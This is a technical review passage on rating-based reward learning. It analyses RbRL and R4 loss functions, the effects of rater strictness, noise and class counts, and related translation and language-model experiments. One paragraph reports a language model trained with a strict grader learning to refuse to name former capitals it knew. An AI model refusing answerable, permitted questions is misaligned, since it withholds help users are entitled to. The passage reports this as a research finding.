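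With two classes, the midpoints are b/2 and (1 + b)/2, and the probability of "good" is

Q(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(G − b/2 − 1/4))).

The curve has the same steepness as before, but it passes through one half at b/2 + 1/4 instead of at b. When the learner boundary b moves from 0.5 to 0.9, this switch point moves only from 0.5 to 0.7. It always lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

In the introductory example, a threshold of 40 put the learner boundary at 0.90. Segment E, which the rater called bad, had a predicted return of 0.80. The original formula already places E on the correct side. Under the new formula, E counts as more likely good than bad, and the loss pushes its predicted return further down. The class sizes on the two sides of the switch point no longer match the rater's, although the boundary rule was meant to make them match.

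Rose and colleagues found the new formula steadier when they varied the rater thresholds. This may be because the switch point moves half as far, so a change of standard shifts the class probabilities less. Nobody has tested this explanation. The effect would also be weak at k = 1, where replacing b with b/2 + 1/4 changes a probability by at most about 6 percentage points.

### R4's ranking loss

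Kharyal and colleagues built R4's loss on its groups of trajectories, which contain one from each class. R4 ranks the members of a group by predicted return, from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. The loss is the average squared difference between each trajectory's rank and its rating:

L = (1/n) Σ (rank − rating)².

In a worked example, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but ranking them by predicted return gives 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3. It falls to zero when the first trajectory's predicted return rises above the third's.

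Training a neural network requires a slope that shows which way to adjust it. Ordinary ranks don't provide a useful one, because they stay constant while the predictions change a little and then jump when two of them cross. R4 therefore uses the "soft" ranks that Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020) constructed geometrically in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*. Each possible ordering of the ranks is a point in space, and these points are the corners of a solid called the permutahedron. Ordinary ranking always returns a corner. Soft ranking divides the predictions by a constant s, the regularisation strength, and returns the closest point in the solid, which may lie between corners.

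For one bad and one good trajectory, let d be the good one's predicted return minus the bad one's. When |d| < s, the soft ranks are (1 − d/s)/2 for the bad trajectory and (1 + d/s)/2 for the good one, and R4's loss is (1 − d/s)²/4. When d is at least s, the soft ranks equal the ordinary ones and the loss is zero.

The loss is also flat at the other end, where the bad trajectory leads by more than s. The ranks are then exactly wrong, and the loss stays at 1 if either prediction changes slightly. Blondel and colleagues prove more generally that soft ranks equal ordinary ranks whenever neighbouring values are at least s apart. So when the reward model puts a group in the wrong order by wide margins, the loss has no slope for correcting the mistake.

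This may rarely matter in practice. An untrained network's predictions are probably close together, and the online version of R4 penalises large predicted rewards, which helps keep the gaps small. On the double-pendulum task, Kharyal and colleagues found that 83% of runs with strengths between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy. Their main experiments used a strength of 1.

### What the theorems guarantee

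The theory behind R4 assumes that the rater has a fixed reward function and sorts trajectories by their return under it without mistakes, that the reward model is flexible enough to represent that function, and that the soft ranks are exact.

A reward function is acceptable if it gives every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. Theorem 1 states that the reward functions with the lowest possible R4 loss are exactly the acceptable ones. Kharyal and colleagues call this set of reward functions complete because it includes every acceptable function, and minimal because it includes no others. Narrowing the set further without extra assumptions might exclude the rater's own reward function.

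Whether the third assumption holds depends on the predictions as well as the ranking method. To support it, Kharyal and colleagues ranked lists of ten random numbers between 0 and 100 with a strength of 0.065. Such numbers usually lie much further apart than 0.065, so exact ranks are expected. But two trajectories just above and just below a rater threshold may have true returns only 0.2 apart. At a strength of 1, even the true reward would then have a loss above zero. Multiplying the reward by five would remove this loss without changing which behaviour is best, provided the network can output such large values.

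Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption and allows each soft rank to be off by up to (√(2n) − 2)/(n − 2), which is 0.41 for four classes and 0.37 for six. The argument applies to one group at a time, so a few groups can still be in the wrong order even when the average error over many groups is low.

Kharyal and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that the rater's own reward function always has the lowest possible R4 loss, but not always the lowest possible RbRL loss. The proof of the second half constructs a reward function whose returns all lie slightly off the midpoint of their class. It relies on the claim that RbRL's loss is smallest when all the returns in a class sit at its midpoint or on one of its boundaries. For the lowest and highest classes, this claim repeats the mistake about where the class probabilities peak.

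The conclusion still holds because RbRL's loss penalises spread within a class. Suppose the true reward gives two bad segments normalised returns of 0 and 0.4, and two good ones 0.6 and 1. The learner boundary is 0.5, and with k = 10 the loss is 0.64. A reward model that gives both bad segments 0 and both good segments 1 has the same boundary and a loss of 0.03. RbRL's loss is thus lower for a reward model that erases real differences within each class than for the true reward. R4's loss does not penalise those differences, but it contains no information about them either.

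Under Theorem 1, the true reward function is acceptable whatever the rater's standard, as long as the rater is consistent. A strict rater and a lenient one with the same reward function produce different sets of acceptable functions, but both sets contain the true one. The theorem does not limit how many incorrect functions are also acceptable. With the threshold at 40 in the introductory example, a reward model that ranks segments C and D in the wrong order still has the lowest possible loss. The guarantee also covers only the rated trajectories, and an agent in training will produce others.

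### Counting the pairs that ratings put in order

A rough measure of how much a set of ratings narrows down the reward is the number of pairs it puts in order, meaning pairs whose members have different ratings. N segments form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a class with n_i members leaves n_i(n_i − 1)/2 of them unordered. Subtracting these for all the classes gives

pairs in order = (N² − Σ n_i²) / 2.

For the ten segments used to compare bucketing recipes, this reproduces the earlier counts of 23, 32 and 33 out of 45. With 100 segments, there are 4,950 pairs:

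| Class sizes | Pairs in order |
|---|---|
| 95 and 5 | 475 |
| 50 and 50 | 2,500 |
| 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 | 1,731 |
| Five classes of 20 | 4,000 |
| Ten classes of 10 | 4,500 |

On a two-class scale, an extreme standard orders about a fifth as many pairs as an even split. Extra classes help only if the rater uses them. The lopsided five-class scale in the table orders fewer pairs than two balanced classes. Going from two balanced classes to five adds 1,500 ordered pairs, but going from five to ten adds only 500.

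A very strict and a very lenient rater can rank the same number of segment pairs but give an agent different information. If the strict rater calls five segments good, every pair ranked by its ratings contains one of the five best segments, whereas if the lenient rater calls five segments bad, every ranked pair contains one of the five worst. The lenient ratings are more useful to an agent that must first learn not to fall over, and the strict ratings are more useful to one that already walks.

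The number of pairs overstates how much information a hundred ratings contain, because the pairs are not independent. An even split between two classes conveys one bit per rating, while a 95/5 split conveys 0.29 bits. A four-class rating conveys its full two bits only when all four classes are equally common.

### Random errors

The theorems assume a rater who makes no mistakes. In a separate analysis, Kharyal and colleagues let the rating of a trajectory vary at random. The expected squared error for that trajectory then splits into two parts:

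expected error = (rank − average rating)² + variance of the ratings.

The reward model can't affect the variance, so the loss is lowest when the rank equals the average rating the trajectory would receive. R4 therefore recovers the true order of the classes if the average rating rises with true quality, even when many individual ratings are wrong. A rater usually grades each segment only once, so the reward model has to average over similar segments.

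R4 forms its groups from the observed ratings, so errors also influence which trajectories it compares. The analysis leaves this effect out. Suppose 95 of 100 segments are truly bad and 5 are truly good, and the rater reverses one rating in ten at random. On average, 14 segments are then rated good, and 9.5 of those are truly bad. If R4 draws one segment from each observed class, about 32% of the groups contain a truly good and a truly bad segment with the correct ratings. Only 0.4% contain such a pair with the ratings reversed. The remaining groups compare two segments of the same quality. In this example, the errors greatly weaken the evidence but don't reverse it.

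RbRL has a similar property if its learner boundaries stay fixed. Setting the derivative of its expected loss to zero gives a value of G that rises with the average midpoint of the classes the rater assigns. If the classes have equal width, RbRL therefore orders segments by average rating, as R4 does. So the noise analysis gives no reason to expect R4 to tolerate random errors better than RbRL. If R4 does, the cause is probably something the analysis leaves out, such as RbRL's moving boundaries or its rescaling, which depends on just two extreme predictions.

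### Pooling a strict and a lenient rater

Two raters can each be perfectly consistent and still break the condition on average ratings. In the invented example below, a lenient rater has a threshold of 10 and a strict one a threshold of 40, and each grades three different segments.

| True return | Rater | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | lenient | bad |
| 12 | lenient | good |
| 18 | lenient | good |
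| 25 | strict | bad |
| 31 | strict | bad |
| 47 | strict | good |

Taken separately, each rater's grades order two pairs of segments, and all four orderings are correct. Pooling the grades orders five more pairs, but four of these are wrong because the segments that earned 12 and 18 now rank above those that earned 25 and 31. More ratings of the same kind would reinforce these errors.

The harm arises because the raters see different segments. If both graded all six, the average rating would be 0 for the worst segment, 1 for the best, and one half for the four in between. Those four would be tied, but no segments would be in the wrong order. Another remedy is to keep the raters' grades separate, for instance by drawing each of R4's groups from a single rater's grades. Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant in their study with people, and they warn that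 raw ratings from different participants may not be comparable.

A single rater can cause the same problem by becoming stricter as the agent improves. The rater then grades the early, poorer segments leniently and the later, better ones strictly, as in the table.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, studied how much anyone can learn from such scores. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random. Each reviewer's scores rise with quality, but the two scales may have nothing else in common. If one reviewer always scores higher than the other, choosing the item with the higher score is right only half the time. They proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee better accuracy than a coin flip. Comparing average or median scores doesn't guarantee it either, however many reviewers there are.

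A randomised rule can do better. It usually picks the item with the higher score, and more often when the gap between the scores is large. Suppose the items are worth 0.2 and 0.8, one reviewer reports these values, and the other adds 1 to them. If the generous reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 1.8 and 0.2. If the generous reviewer gets the worse item, they are 1.2 and 0.8. The gap is wider when the item with the higher score is the better one, so one version of the rule picks the better item 58% of the time.

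This works only with finely graded scores. Suppose two segments have returns of 15 and 30, which both lie between the thresholds of the lenient and the strict rater in the table. If each rater grades one segment, the lenient rater gives "good" and the strict rater gives "bad", whichever segment each sees. The grades differ by the same amount in both cases, so no rule can recover the order of the returns from those two grades.

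### Biased ratings and unbiased preferences

Preferences might seem safer than ratings when standards vary, because a preference needs no threshold. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of feedback mathematically. A contextual bandit is a one-step version of reinforcement learning in which the learner sees a situation, picks one action and receives a reward.

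In the model, the average rating rises with the true reward but may distort it. The main example squares a reward between 0 and 1, so rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 become average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. Two poor actions therefore get nearly the same rating, much as they would from a strict rater. The noise in the ratings also grows with the reward. The learner treats the ratings as rewards, averages them for each action, and subtracts a penalty from the averages of actions it has rarely seen.

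Ji and colleagues prove that this can fail even when the average ratings put the actions in the right order. If the data cover the best actions but not all the others, then in some problems the learner's expected shortfall never goes to zero, however many ratings it collects. A few rarely tried actions can get misleadingly high averages, and the penalty is too small to prevent this when the learner knows only the variance of the noise and not its shape.

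If the data cover every action equally, the learner does improve, but the squared ratings can slow it down. The shortfall may shrink only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings, so halving it can take 16 times as many ratings. With preferences, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so halving it takes at most about four times as many preferences.

The preferences in that comparison followed the true reward with some random error but no bias. Ji and colleagues then gave both kinds of feedback the same bias in a problem with two actions. Ratings needed fewer samples than preferences whenever the variance of the rating noise was at most 4. This limit is generous, since it allows a standard deviation twice the length of the whole scale. The theoretical advantage of preferences thus came from the assumption that people compare without bias. Ji and colleagues conclude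 that the practical success of preferences is evidence that people are less biased when they compare than when they rate.

Simulations of robot tasks often build in a similar asymmetry. A perfect scripted teacher compares true returns directly, while a simulated rater first uses thresholds to sort them into classes. Thresholds are in one way worse than the bias that Ji and colleagues studied, because they give every return within a class the same average rating. A rater with a threshold of 40 and no errors will rate returns of 20 and 30 as bad every time, so no number of ratings will distinguish them.

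A little random error in the rater's judgment can help. Suppose the rater misjudges each return by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. A segment that earned 30 then gets "good" about 16% of the time, and one that earned 20 gets it about 2% of the time. The average rating rises with the return, which is the condition R4 needs, and enough ratings of similar segments would reveal an order that ratings from a perfectly consistent rater would not show.

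## Experiments that make the simulated rater stricter or more lenient

Rose and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a rater's standard affects the trained agent. Their simulated rater divides a maximum return, which they call the reward boundary, evenly among the classes. They varied this boundary, which they describe as a proxy for a human rater's criteria. A larger boundary makes the rater stricter.

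### Moving the thresholds on a running task

Rose and colleagues trained agents with RbRL on the Cheetah running task, using assumed maxima of 15, 20, 25 and 30, with two classes and with six. They ran each setting five times and tried both the original formula for the class probabilities and their own midpoint-based one.

The table shows the thresholds that result from each maximum. The last row, which was not part of the experiments, uses the real maximum of 50. The last column applies the two-class thresholds to the ten invented segments used earlier to compare bucketing recipes.

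| Assumed maximum | Two classes: "good" starts at | Six classes: worst rating ends at | Six classes: best rating starts at | "Good" segments out of ten (two classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 4 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 4.2 | 20.8 | 3 |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 3 |
| 50 (not tested) | 25 | 8.3 | 41.7 | 2 |

With the original formula, the best maximum was 25 for two classes and 20 for six. With the new formula, it was 15 for both. The best threshold for a two-class rater was therefore 12.5 with the original formula and 7.5 with the new one, although the task and the simulated rater were the same. The lowest maximum tested was 15, so an even more lenient rater might have done better.

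These rankings are weak evidence without the size of the differences, and the paper shows the comparison only as a plot, with no numbers in the text. Even if the thresholds had no effect, one of the four maxima would rank best in each comparison, and the same one would rank best in two comparisons a quarter of the time. Other design choices clearly mattered in the same paper. When Rose and colleagues changed the reward model's activation function, which shapes the output of each unit in the network, returns ranged from 130 to almost 300.

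Five runs per setting are enough to detect only large effects. When Kharyal and colleagues trained agents with RbRL on a cheetah running task, the average return was 111 per episode, with a standard deviation of 210. If the runs in the threshold experiment varied as much, the averages of two settings would have to differ by about 300 points to be statistically significant by the usual test. Rose and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress.

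The experiment also moved all the thresholds together. Doubling the maximum from 15 to 30 doubles both the return at which a six-class rater stops giving the worst rating and the return at which it starts giving the best. The first change affects a robot that is learning to take a step, and the second affects one that already runs. The results can't show which change mattered.

Changing the strictness also changed the class balance (illustrated in the table's last column), and RbRL's learner boundaries move with the class sizes. If one maximum performs better, the reason could be a more useful definition of "good" or a more even split between classes.

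The range of standards was also narrow, with all the two-class thresholds between 15% and 30% of the highest possible return. Kharyal and colleagues' RbRL agents earned about 6 points per 50 steps, and their R4 agents earned about 37. Every one of these raters would have rated a segment with the RbRL agents' average return as bad and one with the R4 agents' average return as good. The choice among the four maxima matters most for agents with returns between those levels.

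### Harsh and generous raters in machine translation

*Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) had simulated harsh and generous raters eight years earlier for a different task, translation. The agent is a translation system, and the rater is a user who scores its translations. The true score is BLEU, an automatic measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference translation.

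Training had two stages. The system first learned from about 190,000 sentences with reference translations. It then received about 165,000 sentences without them, and for each one it went through the following steps:

1. The system produces a single translation.
2. The program computes the translation's BLEU score and distorts it to imitate a human rating.
3. The training algorithm uses the distorted score as the reward. It makes the translation more likely if the score is higher than a second network had forecast, and less likely if it is lower.

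This loop has no reward model. The rating's numerical value directly determines how strongly the system changes, whereas RbRL and R4 use ratings to sort behaviour into classes. Nguyen and colleagues measured success with undistorted BLEU scores, so the distortions affected only what the system learned from. On a scale from 0 to 100, training on undistorted scores raised the average by 2.82 points from 38.26 for German-to-English translation, and by 1.08 points from 32.79 for Chinese-to-English. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment five times and tested three distortions, one at a time.

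**Rounding.** For a whole number g, the program replaces a score s with

round(g·s) / g,

which gives g + 1 buckets. With g = 5, a score of 0.38 becomes 0.4. The buckets are equally wide, except that the lowest and highest are half as wide as the others. Six or more buckets did as well as exact scores, even though most translations scored near the bottom of the scale and often left the upper buckets empty. With fewer buckets the gains shrank steadily. With only two, where a translation needs a score of 0.5 to earn anything, the system still improved by at least a point. Taken literally, this means that rounding cost the Chinese system almost nothing, because exact scores had brought it only 1.08 points.

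**Random variation.** Nguyen and colleagues measured how much people disagree using 7,200 translated sentences that several crowd workers had each scored from 0 to 100. They treated each sentence's average score as the truth and calculated how far individual scores varied from it. The standard deviation was small near both ends of the scale and reached about 33 points in the middle, so a translation with an average of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. The program drew each simulated rating from a normal distribution with this spread.

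A fifth of the human variance, which is a standard deviation of about 15 points in the middle of the scale, did no harm. The full human variance reduced the gains by about 30%. Higher variance reduced them quickly, but some improvement remained even at five times the human variance. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that variance was the most damaging of the three distortions.

The simulation draws each error independently. Some of the spread in the human data may have come from workers who were consistently strict or lenient, but the simulation treats any such difference as random error. It therefore can't reproduce a strict worker who scores a whole batch of translations low.

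**Skew.** A third formula represents a rater's standard:

distorted score = s^ρ.

The rater is harsh when ρ is above 1 and generous when it is below 1. Nguyen and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 0.67, 1, 1.5, 2 and 4. For most of these values, the system kept at least 90% of the gain it made with exact scores. The most generous raters reduced the German system's gain by 7% and did not reduce the Chinese system's. Only the harshest rater, with ρ = 4, did serious damage, reducing the gain on Chinese by 35%, to about 0.7 points.

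The table suggests why harshness hurts only when it is extreme. It shows a poor score after skewing, and the skewed gap within each of two pairs of translations whose true scores differ by 0.10.

| ρ | Rater | A score of 0.3 becomes | Gap between 0.3 and 0.4 becomes | Gap between 0.6 and 0.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | generous | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | generous | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
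| 1 | exact | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | harsh | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 4 | harsh | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The systems started with average scores of 0.38 and 0.33. At ρ = 2, the score gap between two translations of about that quality keeps most of its size. At ρ = 4, that gap almost vanishes, while gaps between good translations stay as wide as before. Training therefore responds mainly to the few sentences that the system already translates well. The Chinese system started with the lower average, which may be why the harsh rater hurt it more.

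### Choosing between translation systems

In *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020) simulated the same kinds of distortion for an easier task. They trained eight German-to-English systems and then left them unchanged. For each new sentence, an algorithm used the ratings so far to choose one of the eight, then received a rating of that system's translation. The sentences came from patents, TED talks and general text.

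The experiment compared three algorithms for choosing among translation systems. Epsilon-greedy usually picks the system with the highest average rating so far and otherwise picks at random. UCB gives a bonus to systems that it has rarely tried. LinUCB does this too, and also uses features of the sentence, such as its length. The table shows the BLEU scores (on a scale of 0 to 100) of the resulting translations when sentences from the three sources arrived in mixed order.

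| Algorithm | Exact scores | Random variation | Five buckets | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 35.0 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 33.1 |
| UCB | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| LinUCB | 48.9 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 45.2 |

Naradowsky and colleagues named skew as the most harmful distortion, though they found that the kind of feedback made little difference overall. LinUCB did 3.7 points worse with skewed scores than with exact ones, but UCB did slightly better. Epsilon-greedy did 1.9 points worse, which may be chance, since it also did 2.5 points worse with exact scores than with noisy ones, and noise has no obvious way of helping.

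It is also unclear whether they simulated a harsh or a generous rater. They describe a skew of 0.25 as a harsher critic who tends to give low scores. But they cite Nguyen and colleagues for the idea, and in that paper's formula an exponent of 0.25 makes a rater generous, turning a score of 0.3 into 0.74. They don't print their own formula, so the results don't show whether harshness or generosity caused the harm.

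### What skew changes and what it leaves alone

Skew alone does not change which of two translations gets the higher score, because for any positive ρ, if s₁ < s₂, then s₁^ρ < s₂^ρ. A learning method that used only the order of unrounded scores would therefore learn the same thing from a harsh rater as from a generous one. A method that fits its predictions to the numerical ratings, as Metz and colleagues did for robot tasks, would learn the distorted scale.

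However, skew can change which system has the higher average. Suppose one translation system always scores 0.5, and another scores 0.9 on half its sentences and 0.05 on the rest. The averages are 0.5 and 0.475, so the steady system is slightly better. With a harsh rater (ρ = 4), the averages become 0.06 and 0.33, so the erratic system's average is about five times as high.

The selection study had systems of both kinds. Its general-purpose neural system scored 29.4 on general text, 34.2 on TED talks and 36.0 on patents, while a patent specialist scored 8.0, 10.0 and 62.3. If every sentence had the average score for its source and the three sources were equally common, the general system would have the higher average exact score, 33 to 27. The patent specialist's average rating would be four times the general system's with ρ = 4, but the general system's would still be higher with ρ = 0.25.

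The two translation studies may disagree about the worst distortion because they differ in how much averaging they allow. An algorithm choosing among eight fixed systems can average many ratings of each one, which cancels random errors but preserves the effects of skew. Nguyen and colleagues trained a system that could produce an enormous number of translations and received one rating for each sentence, so random errors had less chance to cancel.

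### When skew amounts to moving the thresholds

Skew followed by rounding does to a rating exactly what a change of thresholds does. Under the rounding formula, a skewed score gets rating k, for k from 0 to g, when

(k − ½)/g ≤ s^ρ < (k + ½)/g.

Raising each part to the power 1/ρ keeps the inequalities in the same direction and leaves s alone in the middle. The lower limit for rating k is therefore a threshold on the true score:

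t_k = ((k − ½)/g)^(1/ρ).

With three buckets (g = 2), the thresholds are as follows:

| ρ | "Bad" ends at | "Good" starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

A simulated rater who skews scores with ρ = 4 and then rounds them rates a translation "bad" whenever its true score is below 0.71. For translation systems with average scores below 0.4, nearly every rating would be "bad". Unrounded harsh scores still contain small differences between poor translations, but rounding removes them. Nguyen and colleagues tested skew and rounding separately, so their loss of 35% probably understates the damage from an equally harsh rater who uses a coarse scale.

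The same conversion puts the Cheetah experiment on the translation study's scale. For a two-class rater, an even division puts the threshold at half the maximum. To move it to a fraction t of the maximum, the exponent has to be

ρ = ln(0.5) / ln(t).

The thresholds that Rose and colleagues used for two classes, from 7.5 to 15 out of 50, correspond to exponents (ρ) of 0.37, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.58. All four raters were generous compared with an even division of the full scale. The translation study found only small losses for generous raters but large ones at ρ = 4, which would correspond to a threshold of 42 out of 50. No published comparison of standards has tested RbRL on Cheetah near that threshold, so the Cheetah experiment gives little evidence about strict raters.

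The match is exact only for two classes. With six classes and an assumed maximum of 20, the lowest threshold is 3.3 and the highest is 16.7. A skew strong enough to bring the highest threshold down to 16.7 would push the lowest almost to zero, so the rater would hardly ever use the worst rating. On a scale with more classes, "more lenient" can therefore describe quite different raters, depending on which thresholds move furthest.

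### Pass marks in the training of language models

More recent evidence comes from language models, where researchers often convert a graded score into pass or fail and use the result directly as the reward. This amounts to a two-class rating with one threshold.

A low pass mark can stop progress early, because an output that passes gets no extra reward for being better. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained on the same task with pass marks of 0.5 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The lower mark worked just as well for reaching 0.5, but at higher levels it achieved 0.30, against about 0.63 with the stricter mark. The most lenient six-class rater in the Cheetah experiment has the same weakness for returns above 12.5.

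Setting the reward threshold too high can prevent a model from learning. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025), a language model estimates a set of preferences and earns a reward only if the estimate is similar enough to the true preferences. When the similarity threshold rose from 0.85 to 0.88, 0.90 and 0.95, the score after training fell from 55.33 to 42.00, 33.67 and 4.33. The paper attributes the low score at 0.95 to successes being too rare for the training algorithm to work with. But if the final score uses the same threshold as the reward, part of the fall may reflect stricter scoring rather than worse estimates.

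### Separating strictness from class balance

In both of these experiments, as in the Cheetah one, a stricter standard also made good ratings rarer. If the set of segments is fixed and the rater makes no mistakes, raising a threshold can only move segments to a lower class or change nothing. An experimenter can keep the class sizes equal only by choosing which segments the learner sees.

Drawing equal numbers of segments from each class, as Kharyal and colleagues did in their offline experiments, would make this possible. Suppose 100 segments have returns spread evenly from 0 to 50. A lenient rater with a threshold of 10 calls 20 of them bad and 80 good, while a strict rater with a threshold of 40 calls 80 bad and 20 good. If the experimenter draws 20 segments from each class, each rater supplies 20 bad and 20 good ratings, and RbRL's learner boundary falls between the 20th and 21st predicted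 returns in both cases. Class sizes could then not explain any remaining difference between the resulting agents.

The strict rater's 40 segments would still have a higher average return than the lenient rater's (about 32 versus about 17), so the strict rater's reward model would be trained on much more good behaviour. To check whether this mattered, the experimenter could also train each reward model on the other set of segments, though the classes would then be uneven.

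Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of classes and the error rate, but not how strict the thresholds were. No rating-based study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied strictness while holding class balance fixed.

In the closest experiment, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions, with another language model as the judge. The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one, and 0.5 for "I don't know." The judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability reached a threshold. At the default threshold, the judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers. Yue and Vance then raised the threshold until the judge accepted 50%, and then 35%.

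The best setting depended on the model being trained. On one set of questions, Qwen's score, recomputed with the correct answers, was 65.5 with the default judge, 70.4 with the 50% judge and 66.9 with the 35% judge. With the same three judges, Llama's score fell from 81.7 to 74.3 to 69.0. Before training, Llama answered about 81% of new questions in this set correctly, compared with 65% for Qwen. A judge that accepts only half of such answers has to reject many correct ones, and more of Llama's than Qwen's.

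Yue and Vance then kept the acceptance rate almost constant and changed which answers the grader rejected. Llama's 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that it answered correctly. Using a grader that accepted about as many answers as an answer key would, they set the verdicts on those twelve by hand and left the rest unchanged. The trained model refused to name 5% of the other former capitals it had known when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when the grader rejected them all. The model's overall rate of "I don't know" stayed between 6% and 8%.

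Two simulated raters that give the same number of good ratings can thus lead to very different learned behaviour, so matching class sizes is not enough to make them equivalent. However, the twelve answers the grader rejected were correct, so this test changed the grader's errors rather than how strict its standard was.

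## Experiments on the number of classes and on rating errors

Researchers have tested the effects of rating-scale length and rating errors more often than the effect of strictness. Most of these tests use few runs, and some of their results contradict each other.

### More classes help one robot and hurt another

White and colleagues compared RbRL, using different numbers of classes, with learning from error-free preferences. On the walker, more classes gave higher returns, and RbRL with five or six classes beat preference learning. On the four-legged robot (Quadruped), more classes gave lower returns, which the team tentatively attributed to its thresholds, and RbRL with two or three classes beat preference learning.

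Rose and colleagues later got the opposite result on Quadruped, using the same code base and the same number of ratings. They published average returns for two and for six classes under 22 combinations of other settings, such as the formula for the class probabilities and the rate of dropout (switching off random units of the network during training). Six classes did better than two in all 22 combinations on Quadruped, in 21 on the walker and in only 7 on Cheetah. Many of these averages come from three runs, but chance is unlikely to explain 22 out of 22. Different thresholds might explain why the two teams disagree, but for most of these runs Rose and colleagues do not report the maximum return that they divided to set the thresholds.

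The best number of classes also depends on the reward model's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. On the walker, four classes gave the highest return at a learning rate of 0.0005, six at 0.0003 and 0.0001, and five at 0.00001.

Rose and colleagues attribute the harm that extra classes sometimes do to the uneven class sizes that an untrained agent produces. That is plausible for online training, but it doesn't easily explain a test by Kharyal and colleagues on Reacher, a simulated arm. The offline datasets in that test were balanced, yet RbRL's return still depended heavily on the number of classes, while R4's hardly changed.

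A high score at one particular number of classes can also be luck. Wu and colleagues tested their combined loss with two to six classes on six tasks, using 2,000 simulated ratings and setting the thresholds by hand for each task. They report that, with a suitable number of classes, it beat training on the true reward on all six tasks. This compares the best of five results with a single result. If the six results on each task differed only by independent chance, the best of the five would beat the true-reward result five times in six, and would do so on all six tasks about a third of the time.

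### The confidence index

Another possible reason for RbRL's sensitivity is that extra classes blur the boundaries unless the confidence index k rises too. Going from two equally wide classes to six would require a k three times as large. Rose and colleagues measured the following returns with the original formula:

| k | Walker, 2 classes | Walker, 6 classes | Quadruped, 2 classes | Quadruped, 6 classes | Cheetah, 2 classes | Cheetah, 6 classes |
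|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 889 ± 28 | 915 ± 5 | 133 ± 30 | 228 ± 228 | 444 ± 29 | 403 ± 13 |
| 0.5 | 891 ± 40 | 916 ± 3 | 178 ± 25 | 370 ± 114 | 372 ± 6 | 453 ± 23 |
| 1 | 923 ± 3 | 931 ± 9 | 149 ± 28 | 478 ± 138 | 481 ± 13 | 413 ± 25 |
| 5 | 873 ± 2 | 914 ± 5 | 248 ± 93 | 474 ± 138 | 455 ± 27 | 324 ± 69 |
| 10 | 839 ± 24 | 912 ± 1 | 197 ± 94 | 381 ± 192 | 427 ± 75 | 420 ± 29 |

These figures don't support the explanation, because the best k was never larger with six classes than with two. It was 1 for both on the walker, and lower with six classes on the other two robots.

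The table is also weaker evidence for k = 1 than it first appears. Rose and colleagues do not define the spreads or give the number of runs, and the entry "228 ± 228" may be a copying error. With six classes on Quadruped, k = 1 and k = 5 differ by only 4 points, while each has a spread of 138. With the midpoint formula, k = 1 was best in only two of the six columns. On the walker with two classes, the average ranged from 839 to 923 across values of k. The same paper's dropout experiment reports an average of 564 without dropout for the same robot and scale, so some other difference between the two experiments evidently mattered more than k.

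The value k = 10 was not the best for any robot, scale or formula, even though the simulated rater never makes a mistake. If k described the rater's certainty, a large value should suit such a rater. In these experiments k behaved like an ordinary training setting, so a good value of k is weak evidence of how reliable the rater is.

### Moving ratings by one class

Kharyal and colleagues tested rating errors on the double-pendulum task because R4 and RbRL reach similar final returns there when the ratings contain no errors. Their program picked a given share of the trajectories at random and raised or lowered each one's rating by one class, with equal probability. R4's returns declined gradually as the share grew, while RbRL failed even at small shares. R4 with 80% of the ratings changed did about as well as RbRL with 10%.

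An 80% disturbance is milder than it sounds. The main offline experiment on this task used four equally large classes. Suppose the noise test did too, and that a trajectory keeps its rating when the error would push it off the scale, a case that Kharyal and colleagues do not describe. The ratings then come out as follows:

| True class | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
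| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 |

The average rating still rises with the true class, as R4 requires. Trajectories rated 3 all belong to the two best classes, and those rated 0 all belong to the two worst, so the comparison between the top and bottom ratings in each of R4's groups is correct. The errors can reverse only pairs from neighbouring classes, and they reverse 16% of those.

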